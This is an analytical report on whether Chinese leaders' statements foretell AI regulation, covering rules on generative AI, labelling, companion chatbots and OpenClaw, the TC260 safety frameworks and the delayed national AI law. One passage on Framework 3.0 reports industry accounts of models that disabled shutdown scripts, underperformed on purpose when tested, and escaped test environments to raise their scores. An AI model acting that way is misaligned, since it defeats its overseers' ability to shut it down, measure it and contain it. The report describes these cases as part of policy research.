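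### Generative AI, day by day

The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI before a Politburo readout mentioned the risks of general AI in late April 2023. In July, the CAC and six other bodies issued the final, binding rule on chatbots and similar services. This rule is the easiest one to credit to the Politburo by mistake, because comparing the readout with only the final version suggests a successful prediction with a lead time of under three months.

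| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2022 | The CAC and two ministries sign the deep synthesis rule |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Baidu opens its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users |
| 11 April 2023 | The CAC publishes its draft rule on generative AI |
| 28 April 2023 | The Politburo discusses the economy and mentions general AI |
| 23 May 2023 | A meeting of the CAC's leadership adopts the rule |
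| 30 May 2023 | Xi chairs a national security meeting that warns of AI risks |
| 10 July 2023 | Seven bodies issue the final rule |
| 15 August 2023 | The rule takes effect |

The sources support both important dates. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), dates the draft to 11 April, as does Han Kun's 2023 comparison of the draft and final texts. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the readout and dates the meeting to 28 April. Jiang and Feng report in the South China Morning Post that the readout was published on a Friday, and 28 April was a Friday.

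The Politburo readout came 17 days after the CAC's draft, so it cannot have predicted the draft. If the CAC followed its usual procedure, other ministries had seen the text even earlier, so the Politburo's staff may well have known about it when they wrote the sentence on risk.

The security meeting of 30 May is no better as a signal, because the CAC had already adopted the final rule on 23 May, according to the order that published it. Xi chaired the meeting 41 days before the rule came out. According to Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the Party warned after the meeting about the risks of advances in AI. At most, the warning could have affected changes that the other six signatories requested afterwards.

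ChatGPT is a much better explanation. Sheehan identifies it as the clear trigger for the draft and mentions no leadership text calling for one. The deep synthesis rule already covered software that generates text, but regulators had written it with fake videos in mind, and ChatGPT appeared five days after they signed it. The CAC published its draft 132 days after ChatGPT's release, whereas for earlier rules it had taken years to get from a first scandal to a dedicated draft.

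The April readout may partly explain why the final rule was less strict than the draft. The draft required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is impossible for a model trained on millions of web pages. The final rule required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and it added a promise to give development and security equal weight.

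The Politburo had also put development first. Heide (2023), in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, reads the sentence as the first sign in any Politburo readout of interest in promoting general AI. An analyst who read it that way might have predicted a softer final rule 25 days before the CAC adopted one.

Other pressures pushed in the same direction, though. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) history of Chinese AI policy describes scholars publishing proposed changes to the draft and Baidu quietly lobbying against its strictest parts. The economy was weak, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3% that June, and the planning agency, which prioritizes growth, was the second agency to sign the final rule, after the CAC. The readout and the revisions probably had the same causes, so someone who followed the economic news and the scholars' objections could have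 made the same prediction without the readout.

### Labels and companions

The labelling rule requires visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden tags in the file. Its most obvious sources are earlier rules. The CAC asked for labels on deepfakes in 2019 and on all synthetic media in 2022, and a 2023 technical standard set out how the watermarks should work.

The July 2024 plenum decision is the best candidate for a leadership signal. It promised to "improve" the management of generative AI, and the labelling draft appeared less than two months later. But the promise covered anything a regulator might do about generative AI and didn't mention labels. The CAC had also probably begun work before the plenum, since two months is very little time to prepare a rule and a detailed national standard. A generous scorer could still count the decision as a third hit.

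The companion rule covers chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the rule's main requirements as content controls, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for children and the elderly. The CAC's notice of 27 December 2025 gave the public until 25 January to comment on the draft. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) reports that the CAC and four other departments released the final version on 10 April.

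In April 2025 Xi called for new AI laws and regulations, Xinhua reported. The draft rules on AI companions followed eight months later, but his call was so general that any AI rule would have matched it. A lower-level body gave a specific warning about three months before the draft. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, point to version 2.0 of TC260's voluntary safety framework, published in September 2025, which named addiction to human-like AI products as a risk.

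The original cause seems to have been an American case, in which a Florida teenager killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the chatbot service Character.ai. His mother sued the company in October 2024. According to Singer and Sheehan, people in Chinese policy circles often cite the case, although China had seen no comparable scandal. An analyst who followed only Chinese texts and news would have missed a case that Chinese experts were reading about.

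The CAC also softened this rule between the draft and the final version. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the two. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm, while the final rule requires only "necessary intervention measures." The final rule covers only services with continuous emotional interaction and exempts tools such as tutoring bots. But protection for children became stricter, with a complete ban on offering them virtual partners or family members.

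In February, Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC probably wouldn't impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, because it wouldn't want to make Chinese companies less competitive, and they were right. They started from a published draft and considered what the regulator could require without doing too much harm to those companies, without interpreting Party language. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* stresses that company resistance is a regular part of the process. One of its examples is an early requirement that developers keep a blacklist of training data sources, which later drafts dropped.

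The five binding rules in the table each took between 90 and 301 days to go from published draft to final version. Because the table includes only finished rules, it omits any drafts that the CAC abandoned, so the share of drafts that become binding rules may be below 100%.

### OpenClaw and the export list

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a person's computer instead of only answering questions. It became a craze in China in early 2026, with people queueing with their laptops to have it installed (Gordon, 2026, *'Raise a lobster'*).

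The authorities reacted during the craze. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state companies had received notices in the previous few days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some notices banned it outright, even on personal phones connected to an office network, while others stopped short of a ban. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. All of these details come from unnamed people, but heise online's *AI bot hype in China* describes a public warning from China's cybersecurity emergency centre.

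The notices don't fit the scale of outcome levels well. They were binding on the people who received them, but no ministry published a rule, and most Chinese companies and households could keep using OpenClaw. An analyst who searches only official gazettes can miss notices like these and undercount what the authorities do. The response came only weeks after the craze, so there was hardly time for a leadership text to come first.

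The export controls are still a draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed controlling 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

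In a speech in Shanghai three months before the draft, Xi urged all countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI. A reader who took this as guidance for China's own policy would have expected the opposite of what the draft proposed.

The government's actions were a better clue than its speeches. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described reports that staff at DeepSeek, the company whose model had just brought China close to the frontier, had surrendered their passports because they might know state secrets. Officials were also screening the company's potential investors and had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures showed that the government had begun to treat AI knowledge as something to keep in the country, though they did not suggest that a list of 23 technologies would follow.

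### Triggering events against leaders' wording

Five of the seven measures have an obvious triggering event: Toutiao and the delivery riders, face-swapping videos, ChatGPT, the Character.ai case and OpenClaw. Only two can be traced to a specific leadership text. Events also explain details that no leader had mentioned, such as the protection for delivery riders.

Officials can respond quickly, as they did to face-swapping in 2019. In February a video that put one actress's face on another went viral, and by April a legislative committee had proposed a ban on such fakes in the civil code. In August an app called Zao let anyone swap faces and quickly became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The CAC issued its first rule on the subject in November. Sheehan thinks the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because monitoring online discussion is part of its job.

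The comparison is partly unfair, because anyone who knows which rules were adopted can go back and find a suitable scandal. It also looks less one-sided when both predictors get the same one-year deadline. ChatGPT and OpenClaw still meet it. The article about delivery riders does too, at eleven months, but it accounts for only one part of the rule on recommendation algorithms. The Character.ai lawsuit came 14 months before the companion draft, and the first face-swapping video came almost three years before the deep synthesis draft, so both miss the deadline. Within one year, events predicted three measures and leaders' wording predicted one.

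Events also produce false alarms. DeepSeek's model of January 2025 was the biggest surprise in Chinese AI since ChatGPT, but the CAC published no draft rule aimed at such models in the following year. The labelling rule came out in March 2025, but its draft had been published six months earlier, before the model's release. To test how well events predict rules, an analyst would need to define the events in advance, for example as any AI product that tops China's app charts or that state media attack by name, and then count how many led to a rule.

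The two predictors are not independent either. ChatGPT probably prompted both the CAC's draft and the Politburo's sentence on general AI. A leader's remark adds little predictive information when the event behind it has already caused wide alarm, and in this case the CAC's draft came first. The 2020 outline was more informative because it showed that the leadership still wanted rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms after public attention to them had faded.

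Neither predictor helps much in forecasting how strict a rule will be. To explain strictness, the Carnegie Endowment proposes a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it believes Chinese technology is strong and the economy is healthy, and loosens control when both look weak. This fits the crackdown on technology companies in 2020–2022 and the softening of the generative AI rule in 2023. But the theory rests on only three completed periods, and the Carnegie Endowment itself notes that the two conditions have diverged since early 2025, with strong AI companies in a weak economy. The theory gives no clear forecast for that combination.

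### Two out of seven

Two of the seven measures (29%) followed a specific leadership text. Leaving out the unpublished OpenClaw notices and the unfinished export list makes it two out of five. Counting the 2024 plenum's promise about generative AI as a signal for labelling raises the original count to three out of seven, while applying a strict one-year deadline lowers it to one. Both hits in the first count come from the same outline, so they amount to only one successful signal.

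The share also depends on which rules are counted. AI Safety in China describes a rule, issued in April 2026 by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, that requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects for ethical problems. Four years earlier, the Central Committee and the State Council had named AI as an area of particular concern in a document on research ethics, so adding this rule would make the share three out of eight. Sheehan notes that the science ministry wrote the first draft of that document, so here too the leadership had taken up a ministry's work.

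The share doesn't show how often signals lead to rules. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other items on the 2020 outline's long list became rules. The outline was a reliable guide if most of them did, but its two hits on AI may have been luck if few did.

It also leaves out changes that don't require a new rule. When the CAC created its register of algorithms, companies only had to file some information within ten working days of launching a service. In 2023 officials began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, which turned the register into something close to a licensing system. Sheehan found that the generative AI rule hadn't explicitly changed the procedure. A study of published texts would therefore have missed this change, although it mattered more to a company trying to launch a chatbot than most of the rule's wording.

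The share also can't be applied to severe frontier risks. The five published rules are all at outcome level 3, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. None of the seven measures requires developers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The measures were mostly responses to popular apps and public scandals, and severe frontier risks have not yet produced anything comparable in China.

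## What followed the calls for AI safety oversight in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the plenum called for an AI oversight system, and in April 2025 Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session. Both signals can now be scored, because their one-year deadlines passed in July 2025 and April 2026. A dozen relevant measures had followed by December 2026, but no published measure requires developers to test for or limit severe frontier risks.

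The lead times below are counted in months from 22 July 2024, when the plenum decision was released according to China Media Project, and from 26 April 2025.

| Measure | Date | Outcome level | Months after plenum | Months after session | Under way before the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | 1 | 2 | – | Probably |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies | 24 December 2024 | 1 | 5 | – | Partly |
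| TC260's draft plan for AI safety standards | January 2025 | 1 | 6 | – | Follows Framework 1.0 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | 1 | 7 | – | Yes |
| National emergency plan | 25 February 2025 | 1 | 7 | – | The revision probably, the mention of AI unclear |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | 1 | 14 | 5 | Probably |
| TC260's emergency-response guideline | 22 September 2025 | 2 | 14 | 5 | Unclear |
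| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | 23 October 2025 (preview) | 1 | 15 | 6 | The revision yes, the AI clause unclear |
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | 10 February 2026 | 1 | 19 | 9 | First version dates from 2024 |
| TC260's AI safety working group | 20 March 2026 | 1 | 20 | 11 | An older group did the work |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | 1 | 26 | 17 | Third in a yearly series |
| Amendment of the Emergency Response Law | 6 November 2026 | 3, if it covers AI | 27 | 18 | Unclear |

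The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is hard to classify because the law is binding but the clause gives companies no new duty. It counts as level 1 here. The emergency plan directs officials and also places no duty on developers. The company commitments are the weakest entry because an industry body organised them.

Level 1 hits in this period are weak evidence that discourse predicts policy. TC260 has published a version of its Framework every September since 2024, so a signal on almost any date from September 2023 onward would have been followed by a level 1 measure within about a year.

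### Work that began before the plenum

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) seven weeks after the plenum. According to its introduction, the Framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced nine months before the plenum. Two days after the release, China Media Project suggested that the Framework might clarify what the plenum had called for on AI. The timing fit that reading, though seven weeks would have been very little time to write such a document from scratch. When the third version came out in 2026, the official announcement carried by Xinhua still traced the series to the Initiative and did not mention the plenum.

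If the Initiative was the real signal of the Framework, it counts as a level 1 hit with a lead time of almost 11 months, and the plenum clause does not count as having predicted the Framework.

The idea for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, predated the plenum clause. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a small group of scientists and policy advisers with foreign contacts, who began working toward a Chinese counterpart after Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes in late 2023. Sheehan reported rumours of such a proposal throughout 2024. The plenum clause may have helped the group win approval.

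The company commitments followed a foreign model too. In May 2024 Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and two other Chinese firms also joined. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a domestic version. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and research frontier safety. AI Safety in China notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis than the domestic version on defining the level of risk at which a company must act.

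The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, followed up by asking the 17 companies to report by March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier pledge in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. In February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, this time on AI agents.

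The national emergency plan is more likely to be a result of the plenum. The plenum had put AI safety in a passage on disasters and public safety. Seven months later, the new plan listed AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual financial activity. The government would probably have revised the plan anyway, because the old one dated from 2005 and the legislature had rewritten the Emergency Response Law in June 2024. But it did not have to add AI to the list, and the plenum clause is the most obvious reason it did.

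Three days after the plan came out, the Politburo held a study session on public safety, and its readout grouped AI with disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. This supports Sheehan's view that the clause concerns public safety rather than censorship. But the plan only directs officials to watch for AI risks. It does not specify which agency would examine a dangerous model or whether anyone could order a company to withdraw it.

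### Emergency response after the study session

Of the measures that followed the two calls, TC260's guideline on AI emergencies is the closest match to either. In April 2025 Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and five months later TC260 published instructions for all three. TC260 may have circulated a draft earlier, which would shorten the lead time.

According to AI Safety in China, the guideline advises companies that run AI services to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, set up response teams and hold drills. It also advises them to be ready to suspend the service or retrain the model in an emergency, and to report significant incidents to regulators.

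The guideline mostly covers familiar incidents: illegal content, leaked or corrupted data, and attacks on the AI system. TC260 sorted them into four grades of severity, and one example of the highest grade is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The only severe frontier risk in the guideline is a model that shares hacking techniques, which it lists as a type of content incident. It doesn't mention models that escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

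The procedure closely resembles China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. So although Xi described AI's risks as "unprecedented", the resulting plan addresses risks the authorities already knew how to handle. It could still be useful in a worse emergency, since companies would at least have a response team and a way to reach the regulator.

Xi's wording also entered the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by AI Safety in China, quotes a passage on "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" that closely follows his April remarks. The Central Committee's recommendations of October 2025 had left the phrase out, but that omission did not predict the final text. The plan also includes a commitment to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, both of which the CAC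 already runs.

The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law came with little public notice. A legislative spokesperson previewed it on 23 October 2025, according to Trivium China's *Amended Cybersecurity Law to include provision addressing AI* (2025), and the Standing Committee passed it five days later. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It creates no new obligations for developers. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do.

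The November 2026 amendment of the Emergency Response Law could matter more. If it named AI, it would put part of the emergency plan into law and be the best evidence that the plenum clause led to a binding result. There is no sign so far that it does. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the law among 15 that legislators amended in a single decision and does not connect the change with AI. Chinese legislators often use these package decisions for limited changes, such as bringing older laws into line with newer ones. Xinhua's summary is too short to rule out a reference to AI, but without one the amendment can't count as a case where official discourse predicted policy.

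### Severe risks in the three Frameworks

The Framework has changed far more than the rules have. The 2024 version already dealt with preventing loss of human control, as a researcher at a government security-testing centre pointed out in a commentary summarised by AI Safety in China. But it mainly covered flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use, according to legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

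TC260 was more explicit about weapons in 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its warning about losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". TC260 feared that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through AI systems that retrieve information, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data. For loss of control over AI, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

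TC260 gave less advice on open models. It warned that criminals could turn them into malicious models, but the only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. This is a large gap because a developer can't switch off a model that other people have already downloaded.

Framework 2.0 already had an opening principle on preventing loss of control, and TC260 kept it in 2026. In the new preface, TC260 describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helps build better AI, and asks whether AI could advance faster than people can predict and control. TC260 also called for quick action on risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

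The examples had also become more concrete. Citing industry reports, TC260 described models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. A new nine-page appendix covers the management of AI agents.

This is strong evidence that loss of control has become a normal subject for China's technical officials. It is weaker evidence that they intend to restrict developers, because TC260 still called innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks. The principle on loss of control also repeats Xi's April 2025 list (laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response) almost word for word. His remarks predicted the wording of later documents better than they predicted new duties for companies.

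### New bodies and their powers

The Association calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Those institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, but the Association doesn't test models itself. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It showed few signs of taking on domestic duties.

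The Association is a network of eight existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist. Several members, including CAICT and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but they did so before they joined. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the Association mostly because it wanted a place in global discussions.

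TC260's AI safety working group is closer to rule-making. In March 2026 it replaced a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. Its vice-chairs come from bodies such as CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-wrote *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which assesses frontier risks in current models. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

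The work plan is more cautious than its chair. In January 2025 TC260 had published a draft list of 24 existing and future standards, which included plans for new ones on loss of control. In April 2026 it named six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the risks of AI applications
- assessing how well organisations manage AI security
- companion chatbots
- AI agents
- safety guardrails
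- data security and personal information

The priorities on guardrails and agents may involve loss of control, but neither loss of control nor biological weapons is a separate priority. A month later, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, published in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. A regulator that wanted to make such tests compulsory could start from this benchmark. But AI Safety in China reports that the tests CAICT scheduled for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this list, and that it was unclear when the rest would follow. There was reason to doubt that they would follow soon, because the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only false answers and the security of coding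 models, which was less than its original 2024 plan.

In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told China Central Television that China urgently needed regular professional tests for corrupted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These tests are more basic than tests for loss of control.

### How the analysts' expectations turned out

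In August 2024 Sheehan listed developments that would show how seriously China took the plenum clause.

| What to watch | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New or stronger institutions for frontier AI safety | The Association and TC260's working group exist | Yes, with limited powers |
| Rules that make developers test for certain risks, drawing on the work of Chinese safety labs | No published rule requires tests for severe frontier risks | No |
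| A body similar to the British and American safety institutes | The Association fills the role abroad but doesn't test models | Half |
| The mission, leadership and powers of any such body | It represents China abroad, academics and a former diplomat lead it, and it has no known regulatory powers | Suggests that diplomacy came first |

Sheehan gave no deadlines or probabilities, so the scores record what China did, not how well he forecast it. The "yes" in the first row is the least informative because plans for a new institution were already circulating before the plenum. The "no" on compulsory testing matters most because no other item on the list would have changed what companies have to do.

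In 2025 ChinaTalk judged that the plenum clause had not yet produced any substantive results. That was too harsh if any new document or body counts, since the Framework, the company commitments, the Association and the emergency plan all existed by the end of April 2025. ChinaTalk was right if "substantive" means a new duty for developers, and its judgment would still hold for severe frontier risks in December 2026. Most of the early measures also had other origins, which makes it harder to attribute them to the plenum. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues similarly found that the Association had not yet led to substantive domestic safety policies, especially on rigorous testing of frontier models.

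Singer, one of the experts whose reactions to the study session appeared in DigiChina, had expected "imminent regulatory action". Eight months later, the CAC published a draft of a binding rule on companion chatbots, but such drafts are common. The CAC published the drafts of its five main AI rules between August 2021 and December 2025. For 79% of the days in that period, another draft appeared within a year. This figure is slightly high because the period ends on the day of a draft. It was therefore safe to predict some AI regulation, but a prediction of regulation on severe frontier risks would have been wrong.

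Toner's observation that little had changed since 2018 fits the binding rules well but misses the growing detail in the Frameworks. Wagner and Zhou's assessment was the most accurate. They thought Xi was amplifying existing policy, and most of what followed extended work that TC260, the CAC or CAICT had already started. Their doubt that he would speed up the standards committees is harder to judge, because nobody knows when the emergency guideline or the new working group would have appeared without him.

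### Whether any binding rule covers severe frontier risks

No Chinese rule published by December 2026 requires developers to test for severe frontier risks or to keep a model below some level of danger. The closest existing requirement is the security assessment for public AI services. Ng pointed out that the CAC could add tests to this assessment for whether a model helps with biological weapons, but no published text shows that it has.

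Chen Yixin's essay is indirect evidence of the same gap. More than two years after the plenum, he was still calling for the "swift establishment" of a risk control system, as China Daily put it, which suggests he did not think one was already in place.

Unpublished pressure is harder to rule out. The CAC turned its algorithm register into something like a licensing system without announcing a new rule, so it could also ask a few large developers in private for additional tests. In autumn 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks. It also reported that the developer of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages, and that the developer of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, had curbed its use for cyber attacks. Schaefer mentions a "willingness to slow model releases" in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*. Officials may have encouraged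 some of this, or the companies may have been protecting themselves from blame.

For forecasting, both signals count as failures at level 4. After two failures, Laplace's rule gives the next such signal a 25% chance of success, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Carter and Woolson's formula puts the upper limit on that chance at 78%. Two failures rule out very little, so the better guide is how often documents like the Framework lead to binding rules.

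### Whether soft rules harden

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to a voluntary American guide to AI risk, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulations much faster. TC260 published its draft list of standards four months after the first Framework, and standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect later that year. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading AI risks.

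Labelling, however, is a poor example of this process. The CAC published its draft labelling rule on 14 September 2024, only five days after TC260 released the first Framework, so the Framework can't have led to the rule. When TC260 later included labelling in a list of standards, the work was already well advanced.

Companion chatbots are a better example of official discourse preceding policy. Framework 2.0 named addiction to them as a risk three months before the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rule on them. Three months is a short time to write a rule, and the CAC guided the work on both documents, so it may already have been preparing the rule when the Framework appeared. The Framework would still have given forecasters an early sign of what the CAC was working on.

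Watermarking is the clearest case of a non-binding text becoming binding. A 2023 technical standard described how to mark AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard followed in 2025. But companies had already been legally required to label such content since the deep synthesis rule took effect in January 2023. The mandatory standard therefore filled in the details of an existing duty, and no such duty exists for severe frontier risks.

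Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which now mentions risk evaluation and safety oversight, might eventually provide a legal basis for AI safety rules. In Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025), the lawyer Zhang Yanlai calls it a foundation for such rules. A ministry can't create new duties for companies without a basis in higher law. But if Ng is right that the CAC could already have required dangerous-capability tests, the lack of a legal basis was never the main obstacle.

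Others see the Framework as a substitute for binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since its work on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Given the companion rule, this goes too far as a description of all AI policy, but it fits severe frontier risks well. TC260 has written about loss of control in three successive Frameworks without producing a binding rule on it, and its priorities for 2026 did not include the standards on the subject that it had planned in January 2025.

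The officials involved may prefer this outcome. Sheehan and Singer say that China's AI policy experts hope standards and testing will make burdensome regulation unnecessary. In a report summarised by AI Safety in China, one large state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape human control but gives the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. A government that holds this view has good reason to keep studying the risk and little reason to burden companies that are trying to catch up with American ones.

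The case for substitution is stronger so far, but some of the planned work is not yet due. In March 2025 a committee under the industry ministry published a draft plan for standards on subjects that include AI agents, risk classification and how to interpret a model's decisions. The plan allowed two to three years, so the standards could arrive as late as 2028. Most industry standards are only recommended, and developers would not have to follow these unless another agency made them a condition for releasing a model.

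## The national AI law that was announced and delayed

In June 2023 the State Council published a legislative plan that mentioned a national AI law. By December 2026 the government had not published a draft. Legislative plans are useful for testing whether official discourse predicts policy because they name a specific law or regulation and a year, which leaders' speeches almost never do. The AI law also matters for severe frontier risks because only a law could enforce a duty to control them with criminal penalties.

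### What the plans promised

On 8 June 2023, the Global Times article *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the NPC Standing Committee that year. Feng (2023), in the South China Morning Post, also expected a draft that year, among more than 50 measures up for review.

Both reports missed that the plan's annex separates bills the State Council planned to submit (拟提请) from bills it was preparing to submit (预备提请). The first group has 17 bills, each with a ministry responsible for drafting it. The second has 34 bills, including the AI law, with no named drafters (State Council, 2023).

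| Year | State Council's plan | Legislature's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 预备提请……人工智能法草案 ("preparing to submit … a draft AI law") | Five-year plan: "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
| 2024 | Draft AI law again on the preparatory list | "Legislative projects" on AI's healthy development |
| 2025 | "Advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI"; no AI law on either list | Much the same as 2024 |
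| 2026 | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 ("speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI") | Research and drafting on AI's healthy development, with review 视情 ("as circumstances allow") |

Legislators seemed less interested from the start. According to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), the one truly novel project in their own plan for 2023 was a patriotic education law, which they passed that October. AI appeared in the legislature's five-year plan that September, but in a paragraph about areas for possible bills rather than among the 130 listed projects.

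The State Council put the AI law on the preparatory list again in 2024, as Geopolitechs (2024) and the National Law Review reported. In a note to clients, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump took this to mean that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024. No draft appeared that year, so the firm was wrong, as Sheehan had been.

In May 2025 the State Council removed the law's title from its legislative plan. AI Safety in China (2025) concluded that there was no rush to pass an AI law, though the subject remained on the agenda. But in April, Xi had told the Politburo that China should speed up work on AI laws and regulations, and a State Council white paper on national security repeated the call in May. Someone following only these texts would have expected the law to advance.

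"Comprehensive legislation" returned in the State Council's plan of May 2026, but the legislature gave it low priority in its own plan. The NPC Standing Committee (2026) scheduled 34 bills for review and named 22 more for preparation. After these, it listed AI as one of four subjects without a bill title. The others were taxation, support for farming and online violence.

### How often a listed bill arrives

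The Party leadership approves the legislature's five-year plan, which the State Council and the Standing Committee consider when they draw up their annual plans. For a government bill, a ministry writes a draft, the justice ministry reviews it, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee for the usual three readings.

| Position of the bill | What happened to bills in that position |
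|---|---|
| Category I of a five-year plan (conditions "relatively ripe") | About 75% received a review within five years |
| Category II (lower priority) | About 25% received a review within five years |
| State Council's preparatory list, 2023 | At most 9 of 34 had gone to the legislature two years later |
| State Council's submission list, 2023 | Up to 16 of 17 had gone to the legislature two years later |
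| State Council's submission list, 2025 | 9 of 16 went to the legislature within the year |
| Under review when a legislature's term ended in 2023 | 14 of 15 carried over to the next legislature |

The five-year rates and the last row come from NPC Observer (2023). The rates are averages for the previous two legislatures and count bills that legislators reviewed, whether or not the bills passed. The State Council figures come from comparing its 2023 lists with those in State Council (2025) and with the Standing Committee's plan for 2026. Of the 34 bills on the 2023 preparatory list, 23 were still waiting in 2025. The AI law and the pharmacists law had been removed from the lists without reaching the legislature, though the pharmacists law was back in preparation in 2026. At most nine of the 34 bills therefore reached the legislature, because the State Council may have quietly dropped others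 too.

The most important step is therefore the move from the preparatory list to the submission list. By then a ministry has the job of drafting the bill, and the State Council has said it intends to submit it. None of the 25 bills on the 2025 preparatory list appears among those already under review in the 2026 plan.

The government also lists far more bills than it can finish. Its 2023 plan named 51, but according to a justice ministry briefing reported by Huanqiu, it sent the legislature only 60 between 2021 and 2025, an average of 12 a year.

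Once legislators begin reviewing a bill, it has a good chance of passing. China Daily reported that the Standing Committee reviewed 39 bills and passed 24 in the year to March 2025. A bill that doesn't pass in one year often continues into the next.

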